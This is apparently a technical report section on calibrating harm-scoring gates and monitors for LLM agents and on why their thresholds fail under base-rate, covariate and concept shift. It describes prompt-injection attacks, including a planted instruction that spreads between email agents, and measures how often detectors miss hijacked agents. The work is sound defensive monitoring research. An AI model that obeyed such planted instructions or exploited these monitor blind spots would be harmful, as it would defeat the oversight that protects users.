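That replacement makes the gate very cautious when harm is rare. If each of ten proposals independently had a 1% chance of being harmful, a gate that missed half of all harmful actions would still keep unsafe episodes to 4.9%, compared with 9.6% with no gate. Ray gives a formula for this case, but using it relies on the base rate staying low, and a hijacked agent might propose something harmful at every step.

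In Ray's tests, each of the 23 judges had only half of AgentDojo's 35 harmful items for calibration, fewer than the 19 needed even for a single step. At δ = 0.05, all 23 gates blocked everything. At δ = 0.10, the gate based on the open model Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of harmful items but blocked 78% of harmless ones. With so few cases, the threshold sits at the lowest harmful score, so one harmful item that the judge rates as nearly safe is enough to lower it. At δ = 0.20, the measured miss rate was 14%, but its upper bound was 26%, so the test could not confirm that the limit held.

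The share of harmless calls that a working threshold blocks depends on how well the judge's scores rank the calls, and more labels can't make up for poor ranking. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, also at δ = 0.10, the gate blocked 58% of harmless calls with a 3-billion-parameter judge and 3% with a 7-billion-parameter one.

Calibrating on whole episodes avoids dividing by H. Each episode is one case, and it counts as a failure if any harmful action in it scores below the threshold. With δ = 0.05, the minimum is 19 episodes, whatever their length. These episodes must resemble those the gate will be used on, including the agent's reactions to being blocked. Recordings made without a gate lack those reactions, so the office would have to collect its calibration episodes with a gate in place.

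ConfGuard has the same minimum, 19 engine histories for a 5% limit and 99 for a 1% limit, but having too few has the opposite effect. Its limit applies to false alarms, so with too few histories the only setting certain to meet it is one that never raises an alarm. With 50 histories and a 1% limit, the monitor raised no alarms.

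## Why does a threshold fail when the domain or tool set changes?

A threshold's false-positive rate depends only on the scores of harmless actions, and its miss rate only on the scores of harmful ones. Precision, the share of stopped actions that are harmful, depends on both sets of scores and on the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful. The correct mapping from scores to probabilities depends on the same three things. A new domain can change any of them, so a fixed threshold may stop more harmless actions, miss more harmful ones, or lose precision.

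In base-rate shift, also called label shift, the share of harmful actions changes, but harmful and harmless actions each look the same as before. The wave of invoice fraud in the first section is an example if the fake invoices resemble earlier ones. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but any given input is as likely to be harmful as before, as when the office has its assistant handle more payments and fewer emails. In concept shift, the same input becomes more or less likely to be harmful. A bulk delete is routine in a test folder and harmful in production, but a scorer that is given only the command assigns both the same score.

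| Shift | False-positive and miss rates | Precision | Calibration map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | unchanged | rises and falls with the base rate | odds wrong by one constant factor |
| Covariate | either can rise or fall | can rise or fall | still right if all actions with the same score are equally risky |
| Concept | either can rise or fall | can rise or fall | wrong by an amount that unlabelled data can't reveal |

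Covariate shift can make the map from scores to harm rates inaccurate when actions with different risks share a score. In the earlier group scored 0.30, half the actions had a harm rate of 5% and half had a rate of 55%. If the safer actions grow to 90% of the group, its average harm rate falls from 30% to 10%, although no individual action has become safer.

Base-rate shift also changes the probability of harm for a given input. In an example from Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, a cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic, even if the disease's symptoms haven't changed. Concept shift here means a change in that probability that a new base rate doesn't explain. The paper also cites an earlier observation that base-rate shift, which it calls label shift, suits problems where the outcome causes the input, as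 a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift suits problems where the input causes the outcome. Agents face both kinds of problem. A fraudster's intent shapes the invoice, so more fraud is close to base-rate shift, whereas a deletion causes data loss, so more deletions are close to covariate shift.

### How the base rate changes precision

Suppose a gate catches 90% of harmful actions and stops 5% of harmless ones. If π is the base rate, its precision is

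0.90π / (0.90π + 0.05(1 − π)).

The table shows what happens to 10,000 actions when the gate moves to a domain where harm is a tenth as common.

| Base rate | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 450 of 500 | 475 of 9,500 | 49% |
| 0.5% | 45 of 50 | about 498 of 9,950 | 8% |

The gate has the same error rates in both rows, but the clerk who reviews its stops sees about one false alarm for every correct stop in the first domain and eleven in the second.

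Precision measured in one domain is therefore a poor forecast for another. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured one detector on three pools of economic data. Its precision was 1.00 in a pool where every case was a real positive and 0.91 in a pool where 82% were. We can't judge the detector from the 1.00, because no alarm can be false when every case is positive. Averaging the two precisions gives a forecast of 0.955 for the third pool, where 10.5% of cases were real positives and the measured precision was 0.183. The same kind of formula as above predicted 0.177. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of agent behaviour, uses this formula to report precision at a stated base rate.

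The formula works only if the false-positive rate is stable, which requires a stable mix of harmless actions. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, scored records of agent runs for signs that an attacker had taken control. One detector, a logistic regression on the tools used and on features such as run length, had an AUROC of 0.879. At its threshold, it flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of the benchmark's "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. If 2% of runs were attacks, its precision would be 12% if all the harmless runs were ordinary, 4% if all were hard negatives, and 8% with the benchmark's mixture. An office whose routine work looks suspicious would therefore get many more false alarms at the same base rate of attacks.

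### Correcting probabilities for a new base rate

Bayes' rule splits the odds of harm for an input x into two factors:

odds of harm given x = [p(x | harmful) / p(x | harmless)] × [π / (1 − π)].

The first factor says how much more common the input is among harmful actions than among harmless ones. Base-rate shift leaves it unchanged, so it cancels when we divide the equation for the new domain by the one for the old domain:

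new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

When the base rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, the base-rate odds fall from 1/19 to 1/199, so the correction multiplies the odds of each old probability by 19/199, or about 0.095. An old probability of 0.50, which has odds of 1, becomes a probability of about 0.09. On the log-odds scale, the correction subtracts 2.35 from every value, so a Platt map needs only a new intercept, b.

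The office's cost-based threshold stays at 0.05 because the costs are the same, but it now applies to the corrected probabilities. This is equivalent to a threshold of about 0.36 on the old scale, since new odds of 1/19 correspond to old odds of (1/19)/0.095, or 0.55. If the office keeps stopping everything above 0.05 on the old scale, it will stop actions with a real probability of harm as low as 0.5%. At that probability, each stop costs €5 and avoids an expected loss of about €0.48.

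A rate-based threshold needs no correction for base-rate shift, unless it limits a share of all actions, as CORA's does.

### Estimating the new base rate without labels

The office rarely knows the new base rate, but under pure base-rate shift it can estimate it from unlabelled actions. If the gate catches a share c of harmful actions and stops a share f of harmless ones, then it stops a share r = πc + (1 − π)f of all actions. Solving for π gives

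π = (r − f) / (c − f).

At its threshold of 0.60, the office's gate has c = 0.81 and f = 0.01. If it stops 500 of 10,000 actions after the fraud wave, up from 180 before it, the estimated base rate is (0.05 − 0.01)/(0.81 − 0.01) = 0.04/0.80, or 5%.

Lipton and colleagues prove that this estimate, which extends to any number of classes, converges to the true rate under three conditions. Inputs within each class must have the same distribution as before, every class in the new domain must also occur in the old labelled data, and the classifier's table of errors must be invertible, which for two classes means that c and f differ. If these conditions hold, the classifier can be biased or uncalibrated.

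In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker estimate the new base rate from the probabilities themselves instead of yes-or-no decisions. Their method corrects each old probability for the current guess of the base rate, takes the average as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing noticeably. Suppose that after the fraud wave the office has 9,068, 432 and 500 actions in its three score groups. The old probabilities for these groups, 0.0007, 0.03 and 0.45, now average 2.4%. Correcting them for a base rate of 2.4% gives an average of 3.8%, the next round gives 4.5%, and later rounds approach 5%.

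Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on three medical datasets, using neural networks trained on equal numbers of each class. The true base rate in the test data was 20%. Their iterative method estimated 18%, 25% and 25%, and the method based on the error table estimated 26%, 31% and 22%. On the diabetes data, correcting with the iterative estimate raised accuracy from 67% to 76%, close to the 78% obtained with the true base rate. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that the iterative method's underlying estimate converges to the true rate if the classifier is calibrated and its error table is invertible. They attribute the other method's larger errors to information lost by treating scores too coarsely.

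These tests used base rates of 10% or more, and estimation is much harder when harm is rare. Suppose the base rate is 0.5% and the formula assumes that the gate catches 90% of harmful actions and stops 5% of harmless ones. If the gate's false-positive rate in the new domain is actually 5.5%, the formula gives a base rate of 1.1%, more than twice the truth. If it is 4.5%, the formula gives a negative base rate. Lipton and colleagues note that this can happen with rare classes, and they replace negative values with zero. Even if only the base rate has changed, 9,900 labelled harmless actions and 10,000 new unlabelled ones leave a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, nearly as large as the base rate. The estimate is therefore much better at detecting a large rise in fraud than at confirming that harm has become rarer.

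A base rate that keeps changing is also hard to estimate. Using only recent actions gives a current but noisy estimate, while including older ones gives a steadier estimate that may be out of date. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022), which studies this setting, warns that inverting the error table can amplify small mistakes in it.

The office can partly check whether only the base rate has changed. If it rose to 5% and nothing else changed, about 432 actions should fall in the middle score group. If 900 do, something else has changed too. Lipton and colleagues propose a more general version of this check, which reweights the old labelled cases to the estimated base rate and compares them with the new inputs. Where outcomes are known, another check is to correct for the base rate and see whether errors remain. Cao (2026) did this in *Testing-Driven Reliability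 Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, applying a predictor of coding agents' success and failure to agents it had not been trained on and correcting it for their true base rates. For two agents, errors of about 14 and 11 percentage points remained, which the base rate could not explain.

Restoring a gate's accuracy can also reduce the number of cases it passes. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, tested a gate on a classifier that assigns users' requests to topics. The gate passes on only the assignments that look reliable. When they raised the share of requests that fit no topic from about 6% in the original data to 30%, accuracy among the assignments passed on fell to 75%. Reweighting the calibration data to the known new share restored accuracy to 94%, but the gate then passed on only 46% of requests. With estimated weights, it passed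 on 69%, and 87% of those assignments were correct.

### Importance weighting for covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the old labels remain valid for each input, but the old data contain the inputs in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting gives each old case the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

so an input that is twice as common in the new domain counts twice. Since the chance of harm for each x is unchanged, the weighted average of any error measure over the old domain equals its plain average over the new one. The office can therefore use weighted old cases to refit the calibration map or recalculate its error rates.

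The earlier example of separate calibration maps used 1,200 emails and 300 payments. If payments grow from a fifth of the assistant's actions to half, each old email gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each old payment a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. With these weights, a raw threshold frozen at 0.60 performs as follows.

| | Old mix | New mix |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| False-positive rate | 14.9% | 13.5% |
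| Miss rate | 15.8% | 18.6% |
| Precision | 12.8% | 23.0% |

The base rate nearly doubles, but the prior correction would be a mistake. It would raise the estimated probability of harm for an email scored 0.70 from 6% to 11%, although such emails are as dangerous as before. The office has to know what kind of shift it faces before choosing a fix.

Weighting also loses information. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures the loss. For these weights it is 960, so the 1,500 labelled actions give about as much information as 960 drawn from the new mix. The loss grows as a few old cases represent a larger share of the new domain. If an input never occurred in the old domain, its weight is infinite and there are no old cases to reweight.

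Nobody can count how often each free-text input occurs, so analysts usually train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and calculate the weights from its odds. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested this on language models that judge whether answers are correct. In an artificial covariate shift, where the old and new scores overlapped and a Platt map had the wrong shape, weighting lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as much as the true weights did. In shifts between real tasks, such as mathematics, summarisation and coding, the Brier score was 0.362 with and without weighting.

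The second classifier separated the old questions from the new ones almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 1.0, so practically no old cases resembled the new ones. After the researchers capped the largest weights, all the weights were nearly equal. The median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24 cases because the weighting had done almost nothing, not because the old and new cases overlapped. Afrin and Shihab point out that this kind of failure doesn't by itself prove concept shift, a changed relation between input and outcome, because it can also come from a lack of overlap, badly estimated weights or too little data.

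A new mix of harmful actions also breaks the exchangeability that conformal risk control requires. Priye and colleagues cite versions of the method that reweight the calibration cases, but these depend on the same overlap.

### Why unlabelled scores can't reveal concept shift

Suppose 200 of the office assistant's 10,000 actions are bulk deletes, and the scorer, whose only input is the command, gives each of them 0.45. In world A, the assistant works in a test folder and 2 of the deletes are harmful. In world B, it works in production and 120 are harmful. The other actions are the same in both worlds, and the gate still stops everything scored 0.60 or more.

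| | World A (test folder) | World B (production) |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk deletes scored 0.45 | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful among them | 2 | 120 |
| Actions stopped | 180 | 180 |
| Precision | 45% | 45% |
| False-positive rate | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Miss rate | 19% | 63% |

The logged scores are identical in both worlds, so any method that uses only those scores gives the same answer in both and must be wrong in at least one. Labelling the stopped actions doesn't help, because all the additional harm comes from the actions that ran.

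Afrin and Shihab prove a general version. If all new actions have the same score, and 25% of them are harmful in one world and 75% in another, any probability assigned to that score is wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of the worlds. Even knowing the new base rate exactly isn't enough. In another example, half the cases score 0.25 and half score 0.75. In one world these scores are perfectly calibrated, and in the other the two groups' rates of positive cases are swapped. Half of all cases are positive in both worlds, but the AUROC is 0.75 in the first and 0.25 in the second.

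A change in the distribution of scores is useful evidence that the inputs have changed, but a lack of change proves little. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested label-free monitoring of a model that predicts from tabular data. On nine of ten datasets, a severe concept shift cut accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points, yet the monitor did no better than with no shift. In a simulation described in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a mental-health classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no monitor of its inputs reliably signaled the drop. A monitor that used real outcomes would have caught it, but those outcomes take months or years to arrive.

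Labels can reveal concept shift, though often slowly. Priye and colleagues simulated it by turning some of the classifier's confident correct answers into errors. When they changed 2.5% of these answers, a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic detected the shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that a changed base rate takes fewer labels to detect than a changed relation between input and outcome. For the office, the most useful labels would come from a random audit of actions that ran.

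Whether a change counts as concept shift also depends on the scorer's input. If the input includes the folder path and a note that the system is live, production deletes are new inputs and the change is covariate shift. The office still needs labelled production deletes to set a threshold for them, but the scorer can now distinguish the two cases and the change is visible in the log.

### What a new tool brings

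Adding a tool usually causes all three kinds of shift. Covariate shift is the most certain, because the tool introduces actions that are missing from the calibration set, and importance weighting can only reweight examples already there. The base rate of harm usually changes too, because tools differ in how often their actions are harmful. Concept shift also occurs if the scorer's input leaves out the context that determines whether the new tool's actions are safe.

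A new tool can also change the risk of old ones. Before the office gives its assistant access to files, an email that says "see attached" can carry little of value. Afterwards, the same email may have the payroll file attached, but a scorer that reads only the text gives it the same score as before. The files may also contain planted instructions, which would raise the base rate of harmful emails and payments.

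Abbasi and colleagues isolated the effect of unfamiliar tool names by hiding only those names from their detectors at test time. With all names hidden and the thresholds frozen, the false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66% for the logistic regression and from 5% to 74% for a neural network that reads the sequence of tools. The training data had contained few or no inputs without a known tool. In a related test, which held out a whole domain with all its tools, the missing tool information alone multiplied the logistic regression's estimated odds of an attack by five to seven for every run. Training the neural network with some tool names randomly hidden kept its false-positive rate between 5% and 7%.

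The threshold can be reset without labels so that the gate stops the same share of actions as before. Abbasi and colleagues did this with 200 unlabelled runs from each held-out domain, which lowered the logistic regression's false-positive rate from 50–72% to 22–31%. For the neural network, however, the share of attacks caught fell to 12–27% in a check that assumed a 2% attack rate. This method also relies on the base rate staying the same. If the gate in the first example kept stopping 9.25% of actions after the base rate fell from 5% to 0.5%, its false-positive rate would rise from 5% to almost 9%.

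No method that uses only unlabelled actions can set a reliable threshold for a tool the calibration set never covered. It is safer to send all of the new tool's actions to a clerk until there are enough labelled cases to set its threshold. The tool may also have changed the risk of emails and payments, so the office should audit a fresh sample of those.

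## How well have calibration maps and thresholds transferred between domains?

Researchers have tested calibration maps and thresholds in new domains for agent tasks, question answering and automated grading. Some kept working, but most studies found a large error in at least one new setting. Few studies measured harm. Many of the scores below estimate the chance that an answer or an agent's run is correct, so a higher score is better, unlike a risk score.

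### Harmless emails in new formats

Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, set a threshold for agents that answer emails and pass their replies to other agents. An attacker can plant an instruction in one email, and it spreads if each agent carries it into its reply. DonkeyRail, a public guardrail, looks for text copied from the emails that the agent retrieved. It uses logistic regression to combine three measures of overlap between the reply and those emails into a score from 0 to 1.

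Xiao set the threshold using only harmless replies, placing it just above the fourth-highest of 192 calibration scores. At most three of those replies (under 2%) could then raise an alert. The replies were split equally among four tasks: acknowledging a meeting, quoting an email, paraphrasing one, and reusing one as a template. A test set of 192 other replies covered the same tasks with new request templates and email formats. Two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, each wrote a full set of replies.

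| Model | Threshold | Calibration replies flagged | Harmless test replies flagged | Spreading replies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | default (0.5) | not reported | 70 of 192 (36%) | 11 of 19 |
| Luna | calibrated | 0 of 192 | 15 of 192 (8%) | 1 of 19 |
| Sol | default (0.5) | not reported | 98 of 192 (51%) | none to catch |
| Sol | calibrated | 0 of 192 | 69 of 192 (36%) | none to catch |

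For the last column, Xiao planted an instruction to add seven to a ticket number and pass the procedure on. A reply counted as spreading the attack if the next two agents both added seven to new ticket numbers. Luna wrote 19 such replies in 72 attempts, and Sol wrote none.

If the 192 calibration replies were independent, zero alerts would show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate was below 1.6%. But the replies answered only 24 request templates, eight times each. If all eight replies to a template always gave the same result, there would be only 24 independent cases and the limit would be 11.7%. Luna's 8% is below that limit, so bad luck with a small set of templates could explain it, but Sol's 36% is far above it. Xiao changed the templates and the email formats together, so we can't tell from this test which of them caused the failure.

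Most of the false alarms were on replies that copied text at the user's request. At the default threshold, DonkeyRail flagged all 96 of Sol's quotations and template replies but none of its 48 acknowledgements. Half of the test replies involved such copying, so an office whose staff rarely ask for quotations would see far fewer false alarms at the same threshold.

In an earlier version of the experiment, where the calibration and test replies shared templates, the calibrated threshold raised no false alarms on the test replies but missed all 13 replies that spread the attack. No other threshold would have done well, because the score ranked the replies poorly. DonkeyRail had an AUROC of 0.998 on its original test data, where the labels recorded whether a particular phrase appeared in the text, but only 0.64 for separating Luna's 19 spreading replies from the harmless test replies.

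### One threshold in four kinds of work

The AgentDojo benchmark tests agents against planted instructions in four settings: banking, team chat, travel booking and general office work. Ray reran a small agent in all four behind two gates, each of which kept the same threshold in every setting. One gate used a 7-billion-parameter judge and stopped calls scoring 0.7 or more. The other used a 3-billion-parameter judge and a threshold of 0.5.

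| | Banking | Team chat | Travel | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded without a gate | 8.3% | 23.8% | 5.7% | 0% |
| Calls stopped by the 7-billion judge | 32% | 35% | 0% | 3% |
| Attacks that succeeded despite it | 6.9% | 10.5% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Calls stopped by the 3-billion judge | 91% | 60% | 62% | 85% |
| Attacks that succeeded despite it | 0% | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0% |

The larger judge scored every travel-booking call below 0.7, so its gate stopped none of them. An operator who had chosen that threshold on team chat would have had no protection in travel booking. In the office work, the smaller judge's gate stopped 85% of calls, although no attack had succeeded there even without a gate, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 26% to 16%. The shares of stopped calls include both harmful and harmless calls, so they aren't false-positive rates.

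Ray also tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful content, on two sets of labelled cases. Its miss rate was 15% on a hand-written set of 60 tool calls and 46% on AgentDojo's attacks, while its false-positive rate was nearly the same, at 9% and 10%. An operator who tracked only false positives would not have noticed the higher miss rate. The AgentDojo miss rate is based on 35 attacks, so its 95% interval is roughly 30% to 62%.

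The comparison has other weaknesses. Llama Guard only answered "safe" or "unsafe", so Ray had no threshold to tune. The AgentDojo cases were written goals instead of tool calls, and other models also did worse on them. A 32-billion-parameter general-purpose judge had an AUROC of 0.998 on the tool calls and about 0.81 on AgentDojo. Ray's explanation for the drop is that categories of harmful content only partly cover violations of an agent's permissions. That is plausible, but the change of input format may account for some of it.

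### An outcome predictor moved to other agents

Cao audited a predictor that reads the start of a coding agent's run and estimates the probabilities that the run will succeed or fail. The predictor stops the run early if either probability reaches 0.95. The data were 4,989 runs by ten models on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For each model, Cao fitted the predictor and its Platt map on the other nine models' runs and kept the threshold at 0.95.

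The predictor stopped 2,822 runs. It forecast success in 2,465 of them with an average confidence of 96.6%, and 94.6% of those runs succeeded. It forecast failure in the other 357 with an average confidence of 96.1%, and 85.4% of those failed. Accuracy differed widely between agents. For GPT-5 mini, only 78% of the forecasts of success were right. Every Gemini 3 Pro run in the test data succeeded, so all the forecasts of success for that agent were right and all 25 forecasts of failure were wrong.

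Refitting the predictor for each model might account for part of this spread, so Cao also left out two models at a time, fitted one predictor on the other eight, and compared its errors on the two. After a correction for each model's true success rate, these errors typically differed by 1.8 percentage points for forecasts of success and 3.9 points for forecasts of failure. The map therefore transferred fairly well to most agents.

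The exceptions were the two persistent errors described in the previous section, on GPT-5 mini's successes and Claude Opus 4.6's failures. Both errors kept the same sign whichever other model Cao left out. When Cao raised the threshold from 0.90 to 0.975, the overstatement of GPT-5 mini's chance of success grew from 11 to 17 points.

Cao then repeated the audit on TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with a new predictor fitted on that benchmark's own runs. Forecasts of failure were typically within about one point of the truth for 27 models. Forecasts of success almost never reached 0.95. Only one of the 29 models had 20 or more that did, and GPT-5 mini had none, so the audit could not check whether its error recurred. Claude Opus 4.6 had 45 forecasts of failure, which overstated the risk by 6 points, with an interval from −11 to 26. The two errors may come from the agents or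 from the first benchmark, and these data aren't enough to tell which. A threshold of 0.95 can therefore be useful on one set of tasks but almost never be reached on another.

### A calibrator for agents in general

In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) tried to fit one calibrator for many domains. Their General Agent Calibrator is a logistic regression that estimates the probability that an agent's run gave a correct result. It uses up to 48 features of the probabilities the language model assigned to its own words, such as its confidence at the first and last steps and how much that confidence varied in between.

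The calibrator was fitted on seven benchmarks covering factual questions, mathematics, science and reasoning, then applied unchanged to GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended assistant tasks that need planning and tools.

| Method | ECE on GAIA | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average word probability in the last step | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.607 |
| Calibrator fitted on factual questions | 0.255 | 0.273 | 0.620 |
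| Calibrator fitted on reasoning questions | 0.258 | 0.268 | 0.619 |
| Calibrator fitted on all seven benchmarks | 0.118 | 0.245 | 0.647 |
| Calibrator fitted on GAIA itself | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |

The pooled calibrator had the lowest ECE, lower even than a calibrator fitted on GAIA itself. This is evidence that fitting on varied tasks helps calibration on an unfamiliar one. However, its Brier score of 0.245 is barely better than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5, so its probabilities were of little use for predicting which runs would succeed.

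The pages on single benchmarks show how much the choice of source matters. The last two columns of the following table compare a transferred calibrator with one fitted on the target benchmark.

| Fitted on | Used on | ECE, transferred / fitted on target | AUROC, transferred / fitted on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | HotpotQA (factual questions with several steps) | 0.070 / 0.082 | 0.732 / 0.729 |
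| SimpleQA | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.304 / 0.102 | 0.629 / 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 0.028 / 0.055 | 0.689 / 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 (mathematics) | 0.081 / 0.048 | 0.792 / 0.816 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 0.504 / 0.031 | 0.645 / 0.644 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the transferred calibrator ranked the runs as well as one fitted on that benchmark, but its probabilities were wrong by 50 percentage points on average. The agents got most of these questions wrong, so the constant term learnt on MMLU-Pro was probably far too high. Zhang and colleagues instead point to differences in reasoning between multiple-choice and open-ended questions. They also suggest that the form of the answer matters as much as the subject, because the calibrator transferred well from multiple-choice to yes-or-no questions.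 On GPQA, by contrast, AUROC fell because the calibrator's weights suited the task less well, and changing the constant term could not repair the ranking.

### Which maps helped when the judge's task changed

Afrin and Shihab ran the largest of these tests, on language models that judge whether an answer is correct and state a confidence from 0 to 1. The tests covered eight English-language domains, including mathematics, multiple-choice questions, summaries and code. The main experiment transferred calibration maps for eight small judges between every ordered pair of domains, giving 448 transfers. Each map was fitted on 24 labelled answers from the old domain and tested on 24 answers from the new one.

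The table gives the average change in the Brier score compared with the raw confidence, so a negative number is an improvement. The last column gives the share of transfers in which the map worsened the score.

| Map | Labels used | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | one other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Isotonic regression | one other domain | −0.078 | 33% |
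| Platt scaling | one other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Beta calibration | one other domain | −0.046 | 34% |
| Platt scaling with an estimated new base rate | one other domain | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling | all seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |

The intervals for transferred Platt scaling and beta calibration include zero, so their average benefit is uncertain. Temperature scaling clearly helped, probably because it has no term that depends on how often the judge's answers were correct in the old domain. Platt scaling has such a term, the intercept b. If 90% of the answers in the old domain were correct, b pushes every confidence upwards, which is wrong for a domain where only 30% are. In a fifth of the Platt fits, the slope was practically zero, so the map gave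 almost every answer the same probability. Each fit had only 24 labels, sometimes nearly all the same, which left little information for estimating the slope.

These gains look smaller when compared with always predicting 0.5, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. The judges' raw confidence had an average Brier score of 0.414, and the best map in the table lowered it to 0.243. Most of the improvement therefore came from reducing the judges' overconfidence, which any map that pulls scores towards 0.5 does in every domain.

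Calibration maps borrowed from another domain appear to do more harm when the judge is better, because it has less overconfidence to remove. The evidence for this trend includes only one strong judge. Four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters had a raw Brier score of 0.299. Platt maps from another domain worsened it by 0.018 on average and made 55% of transfers worse. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger judge, borrowed maps worsened a raw score of 0.232 by 0.052. Platt maps fitted on 16 labels from the new domain improved both scores, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 they made no transfer worse.

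Afrin and Shihab also measured how a map fitted on other domains affects decisions at a fixed threshold. They accepted the judge's verdict only if its confidence was at least 0.5. A Platt map fitted on the other domains pushed many scores below 0.5, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37% and the average decision cost rose from 0.507 to 0.728. The ranking did not change in most cases, and a new threshold could have undone much of the damage.

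### Why an accuracy gap can't certify a transfer

Afrin and Shihab tested whether a team moving a judge to a new domain can label a few answers there and trust the old calibration map if the share of correct answers is close to the share in the old domain. The gap between the two shares correlated only weakly with the damage from a transferred Platt map (0.25, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55). With answers from another language model, the correlation was 0.09.

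The gap does set a lower limit on the error, because the average distance between a map's probabilities and the true frequencies can't be smaller than the distance between their averages. Suppose 80% of answers are correct in the old domain and the calibrated scores there average 0.80. In the new domain only 50% are correct, but the average score falls only to 0.70. The average error there is then at least 20 percentage points, the 30-point accuracy gap minus the 10-point fall in the average score. If the average score had also fallen to 0.50, the limit would be zero, but the map could still be badly wrong, as in the previous section's example of two groups with swapped rates.

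Afrin and Shihab turned this limit into a test that rejects a map when the error must exceed a tolerance. The test has to allow for chance in every average it uses. For six candidate maps at 95% confidence, the margin for each average is

ε = √(ln(560) / 2n),

where n is the number of labelled cases in each domain. The test subtracts this margin six times, four times for the old domain and twice for the new. With n = 16, ε is 0.44 and the total is about 2.7. An accuracy gap can never be larger than 1, so the test can't reject any map. With 1,024 labels per domain, the total is still about 0.33, and in simulations the test caught only 13% of the maps whose error exceeded 10 points. A map that passes has not shown that it is calibrated either. Sixteen labels did far more good when Afrin and Shihab simply fitted a new temperature to them.

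### Easy and hard mathematics

Transfer can look better in one direction than in the other. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, on two sets of school mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder GSMHard. They scored each response by the average probability the model gave to the words of its final answer. They fitted a map on one combination of model and dataset and applied it unchanged to another. The table shows the ECE on the target before and after recalibration.

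| Map fitted on | Used on | Before | Isotonic | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
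| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.82 |

Maps fitted on the easy problems reduced the error on the hard ones, while maps fitted on the hard problems usually increased it on the easy ones. A rough calculation for Llama explains most of this. The model answered 82% of GSM8K and 35% of GSMHard correctly, and its raw confidence was close to 1 on both. A map fitted on GSM8K would lower a typical score to about 0.82, and one fitted on GSMHard would lower it to about 0.35, so either map would be wrong by about 0.47 on the other dataset. That error is smaller than the raw error on GSMHard (about 0.65) but much larger than the raw error on GSM8K (under 0.2).

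Improvement after transfer is therefore a weak result when the raw scores were very bad. Llama's ECE on GSMHard was still 0.41 with an isotonic map fitted on another dataset, compared with 0.06 with one fitted on GSMHard itself.

The worst result in the table came from applying Qwen's temperature to Llama on GSM8K. Qwen needed a temperature of 3.9 on that dataset, and Llama needed 1.8. With Qwen's temperature, Llama's ECE rose to 0.82, which equals its accuracy, so the map must have given a confidence near zero to answers that were mostly correct. This can happen because temperature scaling here acts on the probabilities of all possible next words, and a high temperature can push the probability of the chosen word towards zero instead of 0.5.

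### What the successful transfers had in common

The maps that transferred well corrected an error that the old and new domains shared. Language-model judges were overconfident almost everywhere, so a temperature that pulled scores towards 0.5 helped in 87% of transfers. The easy mathematics problems needed a smaller correction than the hard ones, but in the same direction. Problems arose when the new domain needed a smaller correction than the old one, or none, as with the stronger judges.

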